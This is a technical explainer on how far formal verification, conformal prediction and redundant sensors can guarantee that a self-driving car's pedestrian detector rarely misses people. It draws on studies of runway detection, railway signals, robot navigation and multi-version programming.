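Researchers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. One trained to withstand changes of two levels out of 255 recognised 83.5% of the images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both right and robust for 66.0%. For one trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A pedestrian detector trained this way would probably miss more people in ordinary images, though more could be proved about the people it finds.

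### Proving that the box stays on the person

A detector can also fail by drawing its box in the wrong place. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) developed a way to prove how far the overlap between the predicted box and the true box can fall. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted to verify a network that finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land.

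An existing verifier first computes a range for each of the box's four edges. The method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have. Moving an edge away from its correct position never raises the IoU, so the lowest value occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check.

The annotator's box from earlier is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If noise can move the left and right edges by up to six pixels each, the worst box is the narrowest one, 28 pixels wide, with an IoU of 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. Plain interval arithmetic gives a much lower bound of 0.44, because it combines the smallest possible shared width, 28 pixels, with the largest possible total width, 40 + 52 − 28 = 64. If the required overlap is 0.5, the hit can be proved with the exact method but not with interval arithmetic.

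Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on 40 synthetic runway images of 256 by 256 pixels. With noise of up to 0.0004 per pixel value, the exact method proved an overlap of at least 0.5 for 97.2% of the images and the interval method for 25.0%. Doubling the noise to 0.0008 reduced these figures to 27.8% and 0%.

Those amounts of noise are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, each step between a camera's 256 brightness levels is about 0.004, so noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a step, too small for the camera to record. The method worked better for a uniform change in brightness, which can be described by a single number. It proved 66.7% of the images robust to a change of about two levels.

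Even these results don't cover misses in the ordinary sense, because the network always returns exactly one box, with no confidence score, and so can't fail to report the runway. Cohen and colleagues left YOLO detectors and the clean-up step for later work. They also found that the box became unstable when the aircraft was far away and the runway looked small, a weakness that a pedestrian detector would probably share.

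They also considered a second network that locates the runway's corners inside the box. Another team had proved that network robust on all its test images only up to noise of 0.00000001, compared with 0.0002 for the box. The complete system can therefore be proved robust only up to the smaller figure.

A more realistic kind of change is an object that covers part of the image. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies a network that locates points on an aircraft when small objects appear in the picture. The share of images with a proof stayed fairly stable as objects were added to the background, but it was lower when the objects overlapped the aircraft and dropped rapidly with each additional one. People half hidden by parked cars would pose the same difficulty for a pedestrian detector.

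### Smoothing, and what it costs to run

*Randomized smoothing* works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse their neurons. The system runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. A classifier reports the most common answer. *Median smoothing*, which Chiang and colleagues proposed for detectors in 2020, takes the median of a number, such as a box edge or a score, across the copies.

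The median is useful because a small change to the image can shift it only by a limited amount. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $x'$ be any image at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Then

$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \le \text{median}(x') \le q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where $q_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy results for $x$ fall, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ equals $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the old 16th and 84th percentiles. So if a person scores above 0.5 in at least 85% of the noisy copies, the median score stays above 0.5 for every image within that distance. The system can only estimate these percentiles from a finite number of copies, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

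The distance $\varepsilon$ also covers less than it seems to. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, an attacker could change a single value by 64 levels, but could change all 3,686,400 values equally by only a thirtieth of a level each.

Running the method takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 photographs for a standard classifier took up to 100,000 noisy copies of each and more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 108 seconds per photograph. A car's camera delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so even with only 100 copies of each image, the computer would have to run the detector about 3,000 times a second.

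Engineers can't do all this work in advance, because the smoothed network also needs the copies to produce its ordinary answers. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for both prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

Newer versions are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a simplified model of the network, which speeds up certification almost tenfold. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result. Both methods were developed for classifiers. A tenfold speedup from 108 seconds would still leave about 11 seconds per image.

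Another approach needs much less computation. It limits the network's sensitivity from the start, so that its outputs can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose $L$ is 2 for the difference between the "pedestrian" and "background" scores, and "pedestrian" scores 0.5 higher. Then no input change smaller than 0.25 can make "background" score higher, and checking this takes milliseconds.

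This guarantee is hard to extend to detectors. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to matching boxes by overlap, calculating box positions and the clean-up step. When two people stand close together, a tiny change in the scores can decide whose box is kept, so a smooth change in the network's output can suddenly change the list of detections.

Lébé and colleagues limited the sensitivity of the part of a detector that assigns classes, but not the part that places boxes, and they offer no proof. In tests with kinds of attack not included in training, their detector still scored up to 15 points higher in average precision than an ordinary one. Both detectors had the same training on deliberately altered images.

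### The network in the car may not be the one in the proof

Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. A common 32-bit format can store numbers near a million only in steps of 0.0625. If a network adds a million to a score of 0.7 and then subtracts it, the result is 0.6875. The rounded score falls below a threshold of 0.69 that the exact score would pass.

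Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this effect against a certifier whose code had been formally proved correct. He added a huge constant inside a classifier of handwritten digits and subtracted it in the next layer. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still rated 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of those, he found a permitted change to the image that altered the classifier's answer. In a similar experiment with small colour photographs, he refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

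For normally trained networks at the usual noise levels, the same search found no false certificates. Rounding therefore looks like a minor problem unless someone has tampered with the weights or training has produced unusually large internal values. Murray also developed a check that allows for rounding and still takes milliseconds per image, though only for simple classifiers.

Ordinary programming mistakes in a certifier can do more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a bug in an earlier certifier. The researchers exploited it by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found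 counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The competition has similar problems. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of network, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The designers of that problem set had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere, so its 77 extra proofs may not all be correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

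Whether a network satisfies a property can also depend on the hardware it runs on. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A carmaker would therefore need to verify the network as it runs on the car's own computer, and repeat the verification after every update.

### From pixels to scenes

Even a correct proof of local robustness covers only images whose pixel values are almost identical to the original's. On a road, pixel values change far more than that from one frame to the next. When a person in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat can change by more than a hundred brightness levels.

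Some researchers have tried to prove that a network is robust to camera movement. One set of competition problems uses indoor images and shifts the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In 2026 the verifier α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples in six. A car at 60 km/h moves 56 centimetres between frames, which is more than 50,000 times as far.

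A more ambitious approach uses a *generative model*, a network that generates images from a few numbers. Sydney Katz and colleagues applied it to an aircraft that taxis using a camera in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). Their generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. They connected the generator to the network that steers the aircraft, so the verifier checks a single network with four inputs.

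This makes the statement much easier to write. An engineer can specify "every position within two metres of the centre line" as a range for one number, without a formula for what a taxiway looks like. It also makes the search far smaller, because a verifier can divide four ranges into small pieces and check each combination. Nine verifiers solved all 60 competition problems about whether this network's steering stays close to a simple formula.

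Another set of problems applies the idea to roads. A generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Of 21 problems in 2026, the two best verifiers proved 8, found counterexamples to 12 and left 1 unsolved.

A counterexample may mean that the second network estimated the distance incorrectly, or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place. A proof can also be misleading, because two networks trained together could agree on a distance that no human would see in the picture.

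For pedestrians, the generator's inputs might be distance, position, height, clothing, posture and light. A proof would then cover every combination of these, which is much closer to what a safety engineer wants. But it would cover only the images the generator can produce. A generator trained on the JAAD dataset, which has no fog or umbrellas, would probably produce neither, and the proof would omit them without warning. Even with a proof, engineers would still need to compare the generator's images with real ones.

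### Proving the rest of the car safe

A *perception contract* sets a limit on how large an error the perception system may make in each situation. Engineers then prove that the car is safe whenever the error stays within that limit, and this proof doesn't involve the images. They gather separate evidence that the error does stay within the limit.

Take the crossing again, with the car approaching at 60 km/h. A contract might require the system to report anyone on the crossing within 1.4 seconds of the car passing the 50-metre mark, and to place them no more than half a metre too far away. If the planner brakes as soon as it should, the car uses at most

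$$\underbrace{16.7 \times 1.4}_{\text{before the report}} + \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{position error}} + \underbrace{25}_{\text{braking}} \approx 49 \text{ metres}$$

and stops about a metre before the crossing. A real proof would cover ranges of speed, grip and brake response instead of single values.

The contract can be stated for a whole approach to a pedestrian, so it directly addresses encounter misses. The detector may miss the person in all of the first 40 images, as long as the tracker confirms the person in time. The contract also covers the software that runs after the detector. Engineers attempting such a proof would have had to include Uber's one-second delay, which alone would have used up 19 metres at 43 mph.

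Verifiers can already handle small versions of this part of the problem. In one set of competition problems, they must determine whether a controller keeps a system safe from every starting state in a given region. The systems have between two and six variables, and the best verifiers solved all 12 problems, proving six safe and finding counterexamples for the other six. Describing a car among several pedestrians takes many more variables, but far fewer than the number of pixels in an image.

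Showing that the detector meets the contract is harder, because "anyone on the crossing" describes the world, and no one yet has a formula for identifying that condition from pixels.

### What a proof adds to a claim about misses

Suppose engineers pick 300 pedestrians at random from their operational design domain. The detector finds all 300, and a verifier proves local robustness for each one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of pedestrians without a robust detection, the same limit it gives for plain detection without proofs. The proofs rule out misses caused by slight sensor noise for the 300 sampled pedestrians, but they don't reduce the number of pedestrians the engineers need to sample.

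They must also count every problem the verifier can't solve as a possible failure. The best verifier left six of the 72 objects in the reduced YOLO problems undecided. If it did the same with 72 randomly chosen pedestrians, the limit would rise to about 16%. A carmaker that needs to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 would gain little from such proofs, although the counterexamples could help its engineers find weaknesses to correct.

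A proof based on a perception contract contributes more, because it turns a claim about the detector into a claim about collisions. If the detector breaks the contract in at most one approach in 10,000, and the model of the car is correct, the car fails to stop in at most one approach in 10,000. The detector's rate has to come from labelled data.

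## What can statistics guarantee from a finite set of labelled images?

The rule of three gives a limit on how often a finished detector fails. Engineers can also choose an acceptable miss rate first, then use labelled images to find a threshold that meets it. *Conformal prediction*, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, does this with a guarantee. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks far too large to verify.

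### Choosing a threshold by rank

Suppose engineers want the detector to miss at most 1% of pedestrians. They keep 999 labelled images out of training as a *calibration set*, with one pedestrian in each image. For each pedestrian, they record the highest score among the boxes that fit. They set the threshold at the tenth lowest of these 999 scores. If that score is 0.12, the detector misses only the nine calibration pedestrians whose scores are below 0.12.

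If the next pedestrian the car meets comes from the same population as the other 999, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses them only if they score below 0.12, which would put them among the ten lowest. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The argument assumes nothing about the network, which may be badly trained or overconfident. A worse network gives real people lower scores, so the threshold is lower and the car gets more false alarms.

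Many images contain several people, and the detector may miss only some of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such partial errors. Each image gets a loss between 0 and 1, here the share of its pedestrians that the detector misses. Let $\hat{R}(\tau)$ be the average loss over $n$ calibration images at threshold $\tau$, and let $\alpha$ be the acceptable rate. Engineers use the highest threshold for which

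$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next image is then at most $\alpha$. The term $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in that image. With 999 images and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the rule becomes $0.999\,\hat{R} + 0.001 \le 0.01$, so the observed miss rate can be at most about 0.9%, or nine misses, as in the ranking example.

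The rule depends on the loss never rising as the threshold falls. Misses satisfy this because a lower threshold only adds boxes. When the loss also varies smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$, so the rule isn't much stricter than necessary. In the example, the expected loss would be between 0.8% and 1%.

The choice of images matters as much as their number. An image of an empty street has a loss of zero, so it lowers the average without testing whether the detector finds pedestrians. If 900 of the 999 images showed empty streets and the other 99 showed one pedestrian each, the rule would still allow nine misses, a miss rate of about 9%. Engineers who want a claim about pedestrians have to leave the empty images out. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) does this in its detection experiment by calibrating on single objects instead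 of whole images.

### Very small rates

For an $\alpha$ of 1 in 10,000, the term $1/(n+1)$ alone exceeds $\alpha$ unless there are at least 9,999 images. With exactly 9,999, the detector must not miss anyone. A single miss raises the requirement to 19,999. These should be images of different pedestrians, because a detector that misses someone in one frame tends to miss them in neighbouring frames too.

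The rule of three requires about 30,000 tests for the same target, so the conformal method seems to need only a third of the data. But its guarantee is weaker, because it averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Suppose they set the threshold just low enough to find all 9,999 people. Some sets of 9,999 happen to contain no difficult cases, and the threshold then comes out too high. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is

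$$(1 - 0.0001)^{9{,}999} \approx 37\%$$

To reduce this chance to 5%, the engineers need about 30,000 people, which matches the rule of three. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing method of this stricter kind, which picks the threshold from ranked scores so that the error stays below the limit with high probability.

Results also vary between calibration sets in experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a network that marks growths in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a 10% limit on the share of each growth it misses. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the network missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was within the limit, but the network must have exceeded it in many of the divisions.

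Conformal methods are practical for a miss rate of 1% per image and give engineers a principled way to choose a threshold, but they don't reduce the data needed to show that dangerous misses are extremely rare.

### French railway signals

Some French main lines show signals to the driver inside the cab. Installing this equipment everywhere would be too expensive, so drivers on secondary lines have to watch for lights beside the track. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues, a team that included researchers at the rail operator SNCF, applied conformal prediction to software that could help these drivers.

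One study of railway signal detection used 1,395 images from videos filmed in the cab on 25 lines. It chose the most accurate of several detectors, DiffusionDet, left its confidence threshold unchanged and enlarged its predicted boxes. To set the margins, it measured how far each detected signal in 700 calibration images extended beyond each side of its box. The margin on each side was large enough for all but 2.5% of these signals, so the four sides together should fail for at most 10%.

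Before this correction, the predicted box contained the whole signal for 10.6% of the detected signals in the test images, against a target of 90%. Margins of a fixed number of pixels raised the figure to 92.1%, and margins proportional to the size of the box raised it to 89.4%. The proportional margins more than doubled the area of the boxes.

The guarantee covers only signals that the detector finds, because a missed signal has no box to enlarge. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues therefore also tested guarantees for every signal in an image. They ran three detectors on 3,414 images from 41 lines, with the confidence threshold fixed at 0.3.

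YOLOv5 did best when the researchers counted only detected signals. Its boxes had to grow by about 35% in each direction and then contained the whole signal in 93% of cases. It did well partly because it returned few boxes, most of them accurate, and it did worst when the researchers counted every signal. The table shows how many times longer and wider the boxes had to become, on average, to meet a 10% limit with fixed pixel margins.

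| Detector | At least 75% of an image's signals fully covered | Average share of signals fully covered | Average share of signal area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| DETR, trained further on railway images | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| YOLOv5, trained further on railway images | 26.0 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| DETR and YOLOv5 without further training | impossible | impossible | impossible |

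The last row is the most relevant to missed pedestrians. These detectors returned no box at all on too many images, so no margin could bring the average loss down to 10%. For YOLOv5 with further training, the guarantee holds but is nearly useless, because a box 12 times as long and wide as the original hardly locates the signal. Gauerhof and colleagues would accept only 10% excess size around a pedestrian.

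The way Andéol and colleagues collected their images probably makes their results too favourable. They picked frames from the videos by running an existing detector at a low threshold, then labelled every visible signal by hand. A signal that no detector could find would enter the dataset only if something else in the frame had triggered the detector. Frames without any signal also counted as zero loss. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach low enough risk levels.

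### Missed objects, boxes and classes together

A planner also needs to know what each box contains, as the Uber crash showed. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a detector's output in two stages. It first sets the confidence threshold, which determines how many boxes to keep. It then sets a margin for the boxes and, separately, a list of possible classes for each box.

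The second stage is difficult because it depends on a threshold that was set using the same images. Those images are no longer interchangeable with a new one, so the ranking argument fails. The method therefore uses two thresholds. It applies the cautious one from the usual rule to new images, and calculates the margins and class lists using a slightly higher one that omits the $1/(n+1)$ term. The higher threshold keeps fewer boxes, which makes the margins and lists a little larger than necessary and so preserves the guarantee.

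The tests of the method used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The limits were 2% for missing boxes, 5% for box errors and 5% for class errors. In the main experiments with the detector DETR, the combined error rate for boxes and classes was 8% to 10%, within the total limit of 10%.

The corrected output can be hard to use. The method needs a rule for matching boxes to objects, and a compromise between matching by position and matching by class kept about 26 boxes per image. These boxes were 40% longer and wider than the originals, and each had a list of nearly nine possible classes. Matching by position alone gave boxes only 6% larger but lists of 44 classes. Matching by class alone gave lists of about one class, but boxes 15 times as long and wide. A planner that receives the list "person,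 bicycle, dog or bench" has to treat the object as a person, so it will often brake for objects that are not people.

The losses used for missing boxes also count boxes regardless of their position. If a street contains three pedestrians and the detector keeps three boxes around lamp posts, the loss at the first stage is zero. The error should show up at the box stage, because those boxes would need huge margins to cover the people, but the limit at that stage is 5%, not 2%. Engineers who want a 2% limit on missed pedestrians need a loss that requires each person to have a matching box.

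Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated four of these experiments with the detector YOLOv8. They got nearly the same numbers of boxes but much smaller margins. In one case, the boxes had to grow by 30%, compared with an almost fourfold increase in the original study. They traced the difference to a probable fault in the original software, which misplaced boxes when it processed several images at once. The original errors stayed close to their limits because calibration enlarged the misplaced boxes until they covered the objects. A conformal guarantee can therefore hold despite a serious software fault, as long as the same fault affects both the calibration images and the new ones.

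### From single images to whole journeys

A car's braking changes what its camera records next, so a new threshold can produce images taken at distances and angles that are rare in the calibration set. The new images are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, solved this problem for a four-legged robot that has to cross a room without hitting a chair. They calibrated on whole rooms instead of images. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they found the smallest margin that would make the boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled robot positions. This margin is the room's score. The worst position determines the score, so it doesn't depend on the route the robot takes.

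The researchers wanted the boxes to be large enough in at least 85% of new rooms. Ranking the 400 scores gave a margin of 0.73 metres on each side. They also wanted 99% confidence that their set of rooms hadn't been too easy. This stricter requirement allows only about 43 of the 400 rooms to score above the chosen margin, while a guarantee that holds only on average would allow 59.

Enlarging the box around each chair by 73 centimetres on every side would block much of an eight-metre room. But if the enlarged boxes contain the chairs from every position, each chair must lie where the occupied areas from all the views overlap, and this overlap shrinks as the robot moves. The planner keeps the robot out of the overlap and out of any space the robot hasn't yet seen.

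In 30 real rooms with four to eight chairs each, the robot avoided a collision in 90% of trials. Dixit and colleagues also calibrated on the average position instead of the worst, which gave a margin of only two centimetres. With that margin, the robot classified occupied space as free in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The result agrees with the 85% target, but 30 trials are too few to confirm it. With three failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The simulated tests support the method more strongly. In 100 new rooms, the robot had no collisions and never mistook occupied space for free space. The version calibrated on average positions had collisions in 14% of rooms and made such mistakes in 54%. With different planner settings, the mistakes rose to 2% for the robot using the method and 64% for the version calibrated on average positions.

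For a driverless car, a whole encounter with a pedestrian would take the place of a room, so the guarantee would apply directly to encounter misses. But the chairs stood still, and Dixit and colleagues leave moving obstacles to later work. To find the worst approach to a pedestrian, engineers would have to simulate approaches that no car has recorded. They would also need at least 9,999 encounters to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a far stricter limit than the 15% allowed for the robot.

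*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calibrates the system's actions instead of its predictions. Engineers adjust how far its behaviour may depart from a cautious policy. Because a more cautious setting doesn't always reduce the expected loss, the usual rule doesn't apply and the method needs a separate proof.

### Who is in the average?

A guarantee about the next pedestrian is an average over all pedestrians. If 5% of pedestrians are children, and the detector misses 15% of children and 0.2% of adults, its overall miss rate is 0.94%, which meets a 1% target. Andéol and colleagues (2025) note that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

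Engineers can instead calibrate separately for each group they care about, but each group then needs its own data. Limiting the miss rate for children to 1% requires at least 99 labelled children with no misses, and limiting it to 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. Twenty groups at the stricter limit would require about 200,000 labelled people, some of them in rare postures or clothing.

The car can't apply a threshold specific to children before it has detected a child. It can use the lowest of the groups' thresholds for everyone, which satisfies every group's limit but causes more false alarms. This still guarantees nothing for a group that nobody has defined, such as people carrying mattresses, whose misses are hidden in the average.

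Weather is easier to use because it affects the whole image. Taylor and colleagues calibrated YOLOv8 to miss at most 20% of objects, vehicles as well as people. On DAWN, a collection of traffic images in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in each. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, it missed 28% to 36% at night with a threshold calibrated on clear days, and separate night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit.

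The car still has to select the right threshold for the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera image but couldn't reliably detect fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to groups that overlap, such as children and people seen at night. The guarantee is looser when the calibration is unstable, meaning that adding or removing one image would change the chosen settings enough to affect the errors substantially.

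### Video and a changing world

Exchangeability is a poor description of driving. A car that enters fog will probably still be in fog a thousand frames later. If the calibration set covers a whole year, the guarantee can hold over the year but be badly wrong during an hour of fog. The railway researchers reduced the dependence between their images by taking frames at least three seconds apart in the first study and five in the second. They point out that a system in service will need a different kind of guarantee because it receives a continuous stream of images.

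One response is to give more weight to calibration images that resemble current conditions. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Farinhas and colleagues on artificial data with sudden changes, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just inside a limit of 20%. But the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the calibration data differ from the new data. In practice, engineers don't know that difference and have to choose the weights by judgement.

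Online methods adjust the threshold as the system runs. For a 1% target, the software might lower the threshold by 0.0099 after each miss and raise it by 0.0001 after each hit. These changes cancel out when the system misses one person in 100, so the long-run miss rate stays near 1% even if conditions change. This works well for forecasting electricity demand, where the true value is known a few hours later, but a car usually gets no signal that it has missed a pedestrian. The company could label recordings afterwards and update the threshold overnight, but that would be too late to respond to sudden fog.

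### The price in false alarms

None of these guarantees limits false alarms. A 20% miss rate is already far too high for safety, but to stay within it, the detector in Taylor and colleagues' experiments produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image on DAWN, and between 43 and 117 at night on BDD100K. At 30 images a second, 117 per image is about 3,500 false alarms a second.

A stricter limit on the miss rate may be unattainable at any threshold. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at the lowest threshold tested, 0.001, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 10% on those data. To reach that rate, engineers would have to improve the detector or add another source of information.

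Taylor and colleagues propose setting the price directly. The engineer chooses $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability $p$ of surrounding a real object, keeping it costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping the box is therefore the better choice when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the car should keep every box with at least a 9.1% probability of being real. The method estimates this probability with a separate model, and the estimates can be wrong near the cut-off. In fog, about 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9.1% were real, so the software would discard boxes that it should keep. The method also sets no limit on misses, though one is planned.

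Limiting both kinds of error at once is harder. Lowering the threshold can raise or lower a loss that combines them, and the standard rule can then fail by any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that approximate control is still possible when the calibration set is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds. Angelopoulos gives a formula for how far the expected loss can exceed the limit. With 10,000 independent images and 101 candidate thresholds, the excess is up to 2.5 percentage points, which is too much for a 1% target. The formula also assumes that at least one threshold produces no loss, which may not be true for a detector that makes both kinds of error.

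## Can a second sensor or a self-check catch what the detector misses?

No threshold recovers a person for whom the detector draws no box, but a separate system may still find them. Suppose a car has a camera system and a radar system, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either one reports somebody. If the misses are independent, the chance that both systems miss the same person is

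$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. If the radar system also fails on 10% of the people the camera system misses, the chance is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as high, yet each system still misses only one person in 1,000. Engineers who tested the two systems separately would see no difference between these cases.

### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies on this arithmetic. It builds one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and it describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

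A company needs far less test data if it can test the two subsystems separately. According to an article on MacSurfer, Mobileye argues that if each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together make one at most once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion hours. By the rule of three, each subsystem would have to run for 90,000 hours without an error to support its rate at 95% confidence. Testing the combined system directly would take 2.7 billion hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the requirement at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions after every software update for a car that merges its sensor data before modeling its surroundings.

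Multiplying hours by hours estimates how often both subsystems err within the same hour, not how often their errors overlap. If the errors were independent and each lasted about a second, they would overlap only once in 1.6 trillion hours, so the multiplication overstates the risk from independent errors. Whether the errors are independent matters much more. If 1% of the camera subsystem's errors coincided with an error in the other subsystem, both would fail together once in three million hours. If 10% did, both would fail together once in 300,000 hours.

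Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. Two phones rarely crash together if they run different software, but both still lose their signal in the same tunnel.

Different sensors have different weaknesses. Darkness hampers a camera but not radar or lidar, which emit their own radio waves or light. Fog scatters both visible light and lidar pulses, but radar mostly passes through it. In thick fog, a radar and lidar subsystem therefore depends mainly on its radar, which gives a coarse picture and gets a much weaker echo from a person than from a car.

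Shared weather alone can make it wrong to multiply the two subsystems' miss rates. Suppose one encounter in 100 happens in fog. Each subsystem misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog, and within each kind of weather their misses are independent. Averaged over all weather, each subsystem misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 1,000, and multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of 1.2 in a million. But both subsystems miss the same person in one of every 100 foggy encounters, so the true joint miss rate over all weather is about one in 10,000, more than 80 times as high.

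Engineers can correct for fog by measuring each sensor's miss rate in fog and multiplying the two, but they can't do this for difficulties they haven't identified. A small child or a person bent double might give a camera an unfamiliar outline and a radar a faint echo, and engineers couldn't tell from the average miss rates that both sensors were more likely to miss the same person.

### Separate teams, same mistakes

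Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

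Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every version had failed independently in 1% of the tests, which is more than any did, eight failures on the same input would occur in only about one in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment.

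The likely reason is that some parts of the problem are hard for everyone. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misdescribed what they did. Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, so professional teams might share fewer mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers may use several versions but must allow for shared errors when they calculate reliability.

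### Two networks looking at the same picture

Two neural networks may be more alike than two programmers, because they learn from similar examples. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that direct evidence that a car perceives the road more safely than people do would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. These would cost more than a trillion euros to label, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. If the car had two independent systems, 52 million images would be enough.

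To see what happens without independence, they use the correlation $\rho$ between the two systems' failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each system fails with a small probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

The second term is the product that Mobileye relies on. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, that product is one in a million, and even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term ten times as large. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the car would still need at least 15 billion test images at that correlation.

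They then measured the correlation in pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten letters or tiny photographs. When both networks were trained on the same data, it was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, but each network also made more mistakes, probably because it had fewer training examples. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

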